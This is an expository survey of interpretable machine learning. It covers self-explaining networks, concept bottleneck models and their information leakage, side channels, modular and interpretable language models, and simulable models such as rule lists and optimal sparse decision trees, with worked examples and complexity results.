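People recognise and describe a photograph by parts larger than pixels, such as a curved beak or a red wing, so a separate curve for each pixel is of little use. A neural network can also work with larger parts if its designers divide it into a stage that detects them and a simpler stage that combines them. The combining stage is usually easy to read, but it is much harder to establish that a detector labelled "red wing" responds to red wings and nothing else.

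### A weighted sum whose weights can change

"Self-explaining neural network" is the name of one particular design as well as a description of a whole class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from a linear model and made it more flexible:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in the input, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this input. Neural networks compute the weights and, where the concepts are learned, the concepts too. Each weight depends on the entire input, so a diagonal stroke can count in favour of a 7 in one image and hardly matter in another. In an additive model, by contrast, the contribution of a part depends only on that part's own inputs.

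Without a further condition, this formula would not explain the network's predictions. A network could compute its answer $F(x)$ by any method, set the first weight to $F(x)/h_1(x)$ and set the other weights to zero. The sum would be correct, but it would attribute every prediction to the first concept.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise weights that change too quickly:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

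The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and $J^h_x(x)$ measures how the concepts respond. The second term is therefore how the output would respond if the weights stayed fixed, and the difference between the two terms is the part of the response caused by changes in the weights. Take a network with a single concept, $h(x) = x$, and the weight $\theta(x) = x$, so that the output is $x^2$. At $x = 3$, a small rise in the concept raises the output by six times as much, but a reader who saw the weight of 3 would expect three times as much, and the penalty is 3. A constant weight would have no penalty. The more heavily training counts the penalty, the more closely the network behaves, near each input, like a linear model with the weights it displays.

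The penalty made explanations much more stable. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the explanations from several popular post hoc methods changed visibly. Their network gave the most stable explanations in the comparison. Accuracy on the digits fell only slightly, from 99.11 per cent without the penalty to 98.7 per cent at its strongest setting.

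They also checked whether the weights reflect what matters to the prediction. They removed one concept at a time by setting its weight to zero, then compared the drop in predicted probability with the original weight. This is a cleaner test than researchers can run on an ordinary network, where removing a feature means painting over pixels. But the output is a sum of the terms that the test removes, so a good result confirms that the network uses its weights but is not evidence about what the concepts mean.

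### Concepts that nobody named

When experts supply no concepts, the network has to learn its own. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required the learned concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, and encouraged the network to use only a few of them at a time. To show what each concept means, they displayed the training images that activate it most. On images of digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to stylised 2s. On small colour photographs, the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network trained on these photographs mistook one deer for a ship, apparently because the blue background counted as evidence against "deer".

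Each of these descriptions is a guess by someone looking at a grid of pictures. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter test in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using knee X-rays and ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. They trained linear probes to recover the radiologists' ratings from a self-explaining neural network. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, so the readable formula had not brought the network's concepts any closer to the ones doctors use. Networks trained on the ratings had errors of about 0.53.

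Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in the Bottle?* that the design never required that match. Ji and colleagues object more generally that giving a network a separate structure for contributions does not make the contributions meaningful, because the values inside that structure can still encode spurious correlations.

Later work took two directions. The first addressed the stability of the weights, but not the meaning of the concepts. B-cos networks, introduced in 2022, change the arithmetic of each layer so that training aligns the weights with the evidence in the input, and the whole computation for one input reduces to a linear explanation. Researchers adapted this method to pretrained language models in 2025, according to Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable language models. The second direction was to give the network its concepts in advance.

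### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first stage, $g$, predicts the concepts from the raw input, and the second, $f$, predicts the answer from the concepts alone. Earlier researchers had built such models to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by resizing one layer of a modern network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. They applied this method to 36,369 knee X-rays, where the answer is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They also applied it to 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour.

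They compared three ways to train the stages. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concept values. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its predictions. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
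| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse. This task suits it unusually well, because radiologists assign the grade by looking at the same features that served as concepts. On the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate, although joint training closed more than half of the gap.

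A bottleneck can also reduce the errors a model makes because of misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, while the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 48 per cent. Several species share each concept, so the model sees a concept against many backgrounds during training and is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

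### Correcting a concept

A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it, and $f$ then recalculates the answer. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to zero and read off the new grade. The intervention changes only the model's representation of the patient, so it does not show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur.

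To estimate how much such corrections help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the bird models, but these results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

Interventions also test the labels. If a unit labelled "bone spur" represents bone spurs, setting it to the correct value should improve the answer on average. In one jointly trained model that gave the concepts very little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), corrections made the predictions slightly worse. The model still had a layer of named concepts, but $f$ had learned to use the values in it as something else. Two models with similar accuracy on both concepts and answers could also respond quite differently to corrections, so accuracy before an intervention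 does not reliably predict its effect. Corrections helped less when $f$ was a single linear layer, which is easier to read, than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not say why.

### Information that leaks through the scores

The explanation from a bottleneck is complete only if the concept layer carries no information beyond the concepts. Most bottlenecks pass on a score for each concept instead of a plain yes or no, and the score can carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.92 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores mean yes, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. A reader would think the model recognises ravens by their black wings, although crows have them too.

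In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and carried no information. A model that used only the concepts should have been right half the time, but the bottleneck was right 69 per cent of the time.

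The extra information came from how confidently the network rejected each concept. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score for "is a 4" than one that looks nothing like it, so the score indicates where the image lies among all the images. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the image's position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept stage first, without reference to the task, so leakage does not require training that rewards it.

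Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was yes if at least two of them held. A model given only two of the concepts cannot determine the answer when exactly one of them holds, which limits its AUC to 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only two concepts reached 0.999. Its two scores also encoded the third concept, each predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably represent the missing concept.

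In a model with leakage, a large weight on a concept is weak evidence that the concept matters. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease and relies on its score for "increased tremors". A reader could not conclude from this that tremors are related to the disease in the data.

### Measuring and blocking the leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer, and another for the extra information that concepts carry about one another. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write the first as

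$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the concepts. $I(\hat{c}_i, y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the model's score for concept $i$ removes, and $I(c_i, y)$ is how much the true value removes. If knowing whether a bird has black wings removes 10 per cent of the uncertainty about its species, and the model's score for black wings removes 15 per cent, the leakage is 0.05.

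A low leakage score does not always mean that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, but ECBM scores low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that does not require estimating information, in which a model is retrained after each image is given the concept labels of another image. The labels are then unrelated to the images, so if the retrained model still predicts well, information must be getting through the concept layer by another route. The same paper reports strong leakage in a "label-free" bottleneck, which uses no human concept labels, because its final stage predicts the answer from continuous concept scores.

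The obvious remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in them. On bird photographs, the hard models were also about as accurate as an ordinary network (72 to 73 per cent, against 73). But on PartImageNet, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, their accuracy was only 9 to 10 per cent, compared with 71 to 75 per cent for bottlenecks that pass on scores and 77 per cent for the ordinary network.

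PartImageNet has 158 classes but 40 concepts, and many classes share the same parts. A classifier given the true value of every concept reached about 12 per cent accuracy. Most of the score-based models' classification accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the named concepts, even though those models identified the concepts with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Someone who looked only at their classification and concept accuracy would have thought they were excellent concept models.

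Hard (yes-or-no) concepts do not fully prevent information leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues noticed that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by randomly dividing the data, can together capture a good deal about an image.

### Does the detector look at the concept?

A concept unit may leak no information and still respond to the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic images of familiar bird species with one attribute replaced by an unfamiliar one, such as a different wing colour. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases, which is worse than guessing, although nearly all of them had identified concepts with at least 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs.

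The way researchers label the bird data may be part of the reason. Koh and colleagues found the original attribute labels noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". With these labels, a network can score very well by recognising the species first and then predicting the attributes that usually go with it. The explanation would then present the wing colour as the reason for the species prediction, when the network had inferred the colour from the species. Alshami and colleagues also think the models memorise a list of concepts for each class.

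They also measured how much of the models' evidence for a concept lies inside the region that people had marked for it. On birds, the share ranged from 22 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and the method used to locate the evidence. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are small, it never reached 10 per cent. These figures are less trustworthy than the results on synthetic images because they rely on saliency maps, which are post hoc explanations with their own faults.

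### Side channels

A side channel around the bottleneck changes the second stage to $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$, where $z$ is a set of unlabelled numbers that the network computes from the input. The model can then match the accuracy of an ordinary network with any set of concepts, but in the worst case the concepts explain none of the prediction.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it twice on every case, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by a value that does not depend on the input. Their score is the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which determine the sum.

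Some designs rely on the side channel because $f$ is too simple. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts holds. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the cases, but the side channel can supply "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", and a weighted sum of those works. Making $f$ easy to read can therefore make the model rely more on parts that nobody can read. More flexible models could solve the addition task without the channel, and did so once Debot and Marra penalized predictions that changed when it was off.

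On photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are not sufficient, the penalty lowered one linear model's accuracy at judging whether a face is young only slightly, from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. The model's largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers in this field treat it as a defect to remove. The argument is that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list must be inaccurate, so few people will use it. The aim should therefore be to keep leakage from interfering with the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies what the concepts lack while the information about each concept stays in the component that an intervention changes.

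To encourage this, training adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

which is the average error on the answer after someone has replaced every predicted concept with its true value $c$. The network then has an incentive to take the concepts from the named units and use the remaining units for everything else. In the main example, a bird classifier had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It was right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for a bottleneck designed not to leak, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts improved its answers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two leak-free models have in common if they start from different random numbers. Without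 the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to correction, but they are a less convincing defence of its explanations. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrected concepts while its side channel still carries much of the information it needs, so interventions test only whether the concepts matter. Comparing the five largest weights can also miss other influences, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The gap in accuracy suggests that the model classified about a quarter of the birds correctly only with the help of unnamed information.

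Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a leak-free model with the same 22 concepts could explain no more of the task and would be wrong far more often. That is a good argument for a user who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them. It is weaker for a biologist who wants to learn from the model which features distinguish the species, because the biologist could not tell which of the model's correct predictions the named features explain.

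### Modules that follow the steps of a question

Concepts are parts of a representation, while the modules in a neural module network are parts of a procedure. Andreas and colleagues introduced these networks in 2016 to answer questions about images. Given the question "How many black dogs are there?", a program selects three small networks from a library and connects them. The first finds dogs, the second keeps the black ones, and the third counts them. Another question produces a different arrangement of the same modules. Each module passes its result to the next, so a reader can inspect the intermediate results, such as the regions of the image that the first module selected.

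Training usually rewarded only the final answer, though, so a module called "find" did not have to learn to find anything. In 2020, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues compared the modules' intermediate outputs with what people said those outputs should be, for questions about pairs of photographs and about passages of text. The outputs often differed from the expected ones, even in networks that answered well, which meant that the networks were not following the reasoning their layout described.

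They traced part of the problem to modules that could perform one another's functions. A flexible counting module can learn to compensate for a poor selection of dogs. A module that receives the word "dogs" in a form that also encodes the rest of the sentence can select only the black dogs, leaving nothing for the next module to filter. Simpler counting modules, words encoded in isolation and direct training on the intermediate steps all made each module's function match its name more closely, with little loss of accuracy. From 2023, systems such as ViperGPT avoided training the modules together. In these systems, a language model writes a short program that calls ready-made vision models, each with its own function.

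### Language models with separable parts

A language model has no short list of concepts that covers everything people write about, so its designers have had to find the parts elsewhere. The Backpack language model, which Hewitt and colleagues presented in 2023, takes them from the vocabulary. Each word has several fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors, that are meant to capture its different meanings. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the model predicts the next word from

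$$y = \text{Unembed}\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, v^{(i)}_{\text{sense}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the sense vectors of the words so far, the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ are never negative, and "Unembed" converts the total into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The conversion is linear, so each sense vector always raises the scores of the same next words, and the context determines only by how much. A reader can check a sense by listing the words whose scores it raises most. Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack with 170 million parameters that matched the loss of GPT-2 small, an ordinary model with 124 million.

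The formula closely resembles that of the self-explaining neural network, with fixed parts and weights that depend on the whole input. Both leave the weights unexplained. Here an ordinary transformer computes them, so a reader can see that a certain sense of "bank" contributed to the prediction, but not why its weight was so large.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Companies adopted this design mainly to save computation. Gao and colleagues count it as a form of interpretable structure because the router's choices can be traced. But those choices show only which experts ran. An expert can be as opaque as any other network, and ordinary training does not require it to specialise in anything a person could name. Designs meant to be interpretable therefore use far more experts, each very small. Monet,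 which Park and colleagues presented in 2024, has 262,144 experts in each layer. To check the experts' labels, they switched off those associated with one academic subject and found that the model lost ability mostly in that subject. This is good evidence that the group is specialised, but many of the experts in it may not be.

Other researchers have applied the concept bottleneck itself to language. CB-LLM, from 2025, combines named concepts with a side channel and trains the channel adversarially, so that a second network cannot recover the concepts from it. This removes duplicated information but does not limit how much other information the channel carries. An older alternative, codebook features, uses no labels and restricts the network's internal states to combinations of entries from a learned list. Gao and colleagues note that the evidence for codebook features comes from fairly small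 models and few tasks.

The largest of these designs is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in 2026. Its unsupervised concepts raise the same difficulty as a side channel, because they influence the output but nobody assigned them a meaning in advance. Barbiero and colleagues' favourable results apply only to the model without these concepts.

### Separate wiring and separate meaning

Two properties are easy to confuse in all these designs. A network has structural separation if its parts are wired separately, so that a reader can tell what each one contributes, and semantic separation if each part means one thing. Debot and Marra draw a related distinction and show with a simple example that either property can occur without the other. If a single unnamed unit encodes the answer and a linear layer reads it off, the arithmetic is clear but the unit means nothing to the reader. If a large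 neural network combines pure, well-labelled concepts, each input is meaningful but a reader can't follow how the network combines them.

Structural and semantic separation protect against different errors in a description. In the statement "diagonal strokes added 2.1 to the score for a 7", structural separation guarantees the 2.1, because the output is a sum and 2.1 is one of its terms. Whether diagonal strokes were responsible depends on semantic separation. If the label is wrong, the statement is false, and the exact number may make a reader trust it more. Structural separation still limits the doubt to the labels, which a researcher can test one at a time.

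By contrast, readable neurons in an ordinary language model may have correct labels, but they lack the structural separation that weight-sparse training is meant to add.

Structural separation is also far easier to verify. A network's design shows whether $f$ receives only the concepts, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a concept has a single meaning. Alshami and colleagues applied two automatic measures to bottlenecks that learn their own visual concepts. The first uses a language model to describe the image regions that activate a concept and checks how much the descriptions vary. By this measure, the concepts were highly polysemantic. The second checks whether the regions fall into visually distinct groups, and by this measure most of the same concepts had one meaning. Alshami and colleagues prefer the second because it agrees with earlier studies in which people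 judged the concepts.

Even a bottleneck with perfect labels and no leakage explains only its second stage. For example, it shows how bone spurs and a narrow joint lead to a severe arthritis grade. But an ordinary deep network makes the step from the X-ray to "bone spur", so a radiologist who sees no spur can overrule the model but cannot find out which feature of the image was misidentified as one.

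## Simulability: models a person can work through from input to output

The intended reader of a simulable model can follow every step from the input to the output. They don't have to take any step on trust, whereas the radiologist has to trust the step from the X-ray to "bone spur". The usual examples of simulable models are short rule lists, small decision trees and scoring systems.

### What a reader has to be able to do

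Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable if its intended reader "is able to internally simulate and reason about its entire decision-making process". This has to hold for any input. In Lipton's strictest sense, "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". Lipton also suggests that a person given the input and parameters should be able to "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction" in reasonable time.

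These definitions mix abilities that do not always go together:

- Computing one prediction by hand depends on how many steps the model takes for one case.
- Holding the whole model in mind depends on its total size.
- Predicting the output without computing it depends on how regular the model's behaviour is.

A full decision tree of depth 20 has more than a million leaves, but each case passes through only 20 tests. A person can therefore compute a prediction by hand without being able to hold the whole tree in mind. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the computation. Murdoch and colleagues require that a person be able to reason about the entire process, so this tree does not meet their definition.

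A person can also predict a model's output without computing it. Someone who has noticed that the sleep apnea score flags every man with a listed risk factor can predict the result for most men without adding up any points. But a person can predict a model well without understanding it. If a model rejects 95 per cent of loan applications, a person who always guesses "rejected" will be right 95 per cent of the time.

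Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human abilities are limited enough to keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude.

### The stroke list, clause by clause

The seven-clause stroke list comes from Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*. Of their 12,586 patients, 14 per cent had a stroke within a year. The program could choose from 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and gender, and it produced this list:

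| Clause | Condition | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | Altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Age 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

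Take a patient of 66 who has had a transient ischaemic attack but has neither hemiplegia nor a cerebrovascular disorder. Clause 1 does not apply, because it requires hemiplegia as well as age, and neither does clause 2. Clause 3 applies, so the prediction is 23.8 per cent and the reader stops. The patient also meets the condition in clause 6, but that clause has no effect on the prediction.

A clause therefore covers fewer people than its wording suggests. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, state the rule formally. If $p_k$ is the condition in clause $k$, that clause decides the case $x$ only when

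$$\neg p_1(x) \wedge \neg p_2(x) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg p_{k-1}(x) \wedge p_k(x)$$

In words, every earlier condition must be false and this one must be true. Letham and colleagues estimate each risk from only the patients who reach the clause and meet its condition:

$$\text{risk}_k = \frac{1 + \text{strokes among these patients}}{2 + \text{number of these patients}}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 100 per cent when there are very few patients.

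Suppose 100 patients have had a transient ischaemic attack, and 40 of them also have a cerebrovascular disorder. If 20 of those 40 and 14 of the other 60 go on to have a stroke, the risk for the whole group is 34 per cent. But clause 2 has already removed the 40, so the risk given in clause 3 would be about 23 per cent. A doctor who read only clause 3 would underestimate the risk of stroke after a transient ischaemic attack.

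Clause 6 is even easier to misread. The 4.6 per cent is the risk for patients of 70 or under who are left after the first five clauses have removed patients with serious conditions, not the risk for everyone of 70 or under. Written out in full, clause 6 would need all five earlier exclusions as well as the age limit.

The list has only seven lines, so a doctor can find its odd cases by reading it. A patient of 55 with hemiplegia and none of the other listed conditions fails clause 1 because of age and reaches clause 6, which predicts a risk of 4.6 per cent. A doctor might well object to this prediction, because hemiplegia often results from a severe stroke. Such patients may be rare, since most would probably also have a record of cerebrovascular disorder.

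### Learning a short list

Letham and colleagues built the list from about 2,200 candidates, all single conditions or pairs of conditions that passed a frequency threshold of 10 per cent. Each possible list was an ordered selection from these candidates. The method scores a list by multiplying how well it fits the data by a prior probability that favours few clauses with few conditions each.

The program explores the lists by randomly moving, adding or removing a clause, and it tends to keep changes that improve the score. The prior gave more weight to lists with about three rules and one condition per rule, but longer lists were still possible. The data outweighed the prior, and all five lists that the researchers fitted to different parts of the data had a length of seven.

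Angelino and colleagues wrote a program, CORELS, that can show that no better rule list exists, which random search cannot do. Its three-rule list for whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no rearrest for everyone else. The researchers found such lists about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS system on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

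Lists are easier to use without calculation when the risk has to decrease from each clause to the next, as in the falling rule lists that Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe. A patient who stops at clause 4 is then at lower risk than anyone who stopped earlier. The stroke list breaks this rule at clauses 5 and 7. When the data do not fit a strictly falling pattern, a later version of the method penalises rises in risk instead of forbidding them.

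### Proving that a small tree is the best one

A decision tree is less restricted than a rule list, because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. Programs have usually grown trees greedily, choosing the best first question and then the best question for each branch, without revising earlier choices. A tree with a poor first question can then need many extra splits to compensate.

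Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, instead search for the tree $d$ that minimises

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda H_d$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the tree misclassifies, $H_d$ is its number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a tree with 5 leaves that misclassifies 20 per cent of cases scores 0.25.

Checking every tree is impossible. With only 10 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 5 million trees up to depth 3 and more than $10^{20}$ up to depth 4. Hu and colleagues use branch and bound, a method that discards large groups of trees without examining them. It works as follows:

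1. The program keeps the best score found so far, say 0.25.
2. It takes a partly built tree and divides its leaves into those it will keep and those it may still split.
3. It adds the errors in the kept leaves to the penalty for all the current leaves. Further splitting cannot remove these errors or reduce the number of leaves, so the sum is a lower bound on the score of every tree that grows from this one.
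4. If the bound is no better than the best score, the program discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it.

Suppose a partial tree has 4 leaves, and the ones it will keep misclassify 22 per cent of all cases. Its bound is 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.26, so no tree grown from it could beat 0.25, even if later splits classified every other case correctly. If the kept leaves misclassified 20.5 per cent, the bound would be 0.245, but any further split would add a leaf and raise it to 0.255, so the program can discard those larger trees too.

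Contradictory records tighten the bound further, because every tree gets at least one of two people wrong if they have identical inputs and different outcomes. Once no remaining partial tree has a bound below the best score found so far, the program has proved that the tree with that score is optimal.

The penalty also limits an optimal tree to $1/(2\lambda)$ leaves and requires a final split to correct the predictions for at least a share $\lambda$ of the cases. On COMPAS records of 7,215 people, Hu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.005$, so such a split had to correct the prediction for at least 37 people. The resulting tree classified 66.9 per cent of people correctly. But this penalty would have allowed up to 100 leaves, so a designer who wants a simulable tree has to choose $\lambda$ large enough that a reader can work through the tree, or cap the depth as well.

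Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, made the search faster by recognising when different sequences of questions lead to the same group of cases. The best way to split that group doesn't depend on how the cases got there, so the program works it out only once. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best score and stops when they meet. If someone stops it early, the gap between the bounds shows how far from optimal the tree might be.

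Numeric inputs remain difficult because every possible cut-off becomes a separate yes-or-no question. A common shortcut ignores cut-offs between neighbouring cases that have the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset in which this lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) still describes exhaustive search over cut-offs as prohibitive and uses bounds to rule out whole ranges of them.

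*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) reports that many exact methods, if interrupted, return lopsided or unfinished trees that can be worse than greedy ones. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) aims for near-optimal rather than optimal trees to gain speed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also found that models optimised for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

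A proof that a tree is optimal applies only to the training data, the chosen penalty and the available questions. The tree may still describe the world incorrectly, and a very different tree may score almost as well.

### Models that meet one constraint and fail another

These examples show that sparsity, compositionality and simulability are separate properties:

| Model | Sparse | Compositional | Simulable |
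|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 1,000 non-zero coefficients | Yes, if it has a million inputs to choose from | Yes | No |
| Tree of depth 20 on three numeric inputs | In inputs, but not in leaves | Yes, one path at a time | No |
| Seven-clause stroke list | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| "Treat if more than 10 of these 50 symptoms are present" | No, it uses every input | Yes | Yes |

The linear model is not simulable because it requires too much arithmetic for a person to work through. If a person took ten seconds to multiply each input by its coefficient and add the result, one prediction would take nearly three hours.

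The deep tree is hard for a different reason. It may have a million paths. Any single path is easy to summarise, because twenty tests on three numeric inputs reduce to at most a lower and an upper limit for each input.

The stroke list has the opposite weakness. A reader can work through all of it, but only clause 1 can be understood correctly on its own. Writing the exclusions into the other clauses would make them independent but would lengthen the list.

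A simulable model need not be sparse in its inputs. The symptom count uses all 50 symptoms but treats them alike, so one sentence describes the whole rule. Simulability requires a short total description, and using few inputs is only one way to get it.

### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Whether a model is simulable depends on the reader, which makes general comparisons difficult. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) replaced the reader with a computer. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about the predictions of its models.

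One example is a model that approves or rejects loans based on yes-or-no answers. In the table below, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no fast method of finding one exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. A coNP-complete problem also has no fast method unless P = NP, but a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe the problems marked $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P are harder still.

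| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular answers guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these answers would the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

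The fast method for reversing a linear model's decision ranks the answers by how strongly each supports the decision, then flips them in that order until the decision changes. For a tree, the fast method works upward from the leaves and records at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite outcome.

Trees and linear models thus do better than neural networks, as most people would expect, but neither does better than the other on every question. Counting is hard for linear models because there are so many combinations of answers. It becomes much easier when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. Under a standard type of assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for a restricted class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with 6.

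*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single decisions to questions about a model's overall logic.

Rule list predictions are harder to explain than the models' reputation suggests. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) looked for a minimal reason, a set of facts that guarantees the prediction but no longer does if any fact is removed. A computer can find a minimal reason quickly for a tree, although finding the smallest one is hard. For a rule list, finding even one is NP-hard.

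The cause is the same dependence on earlier clauses that makes the stroke list easy to misread. An input reaches the default only if it meets none of the earlier conditions. With enough clauses, deciding whether any such input exists is already NP-complete.

The clause that decides a case can also be a poor guide to the reason for the prediction. In an example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, the deciding clause has four conditions, but two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. In the stroke list, by contrast, clause 3 has only one condition, but three facts are needed to guarantee the prediction of 23.8 per cent for the 66-year-old patient: a transient ischaemic attack, no cerebrovascular disorder and no hemiplegia.

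### Does computational difficulty track human difficulty?

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) concludes from the NP-hardness result that explaining a rule list is in general beyond a human decision-maker. That is right for lists of unlimited length. But NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case as models get larger, so we can infer little from it about a list with seven clauses. A person can find the three facts behind the stroke prediction by checking two earlier clauses.

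Even for larger lists, the worst case seems uncommon. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that standard solvers were very efficient at explaining the kind of lists people use, and could usually find every minimal reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) likewise describes explaining rule lists as hard in theory but efficient in practice. It adds that even an explanation computed efficiently may be too large for a person to take in.

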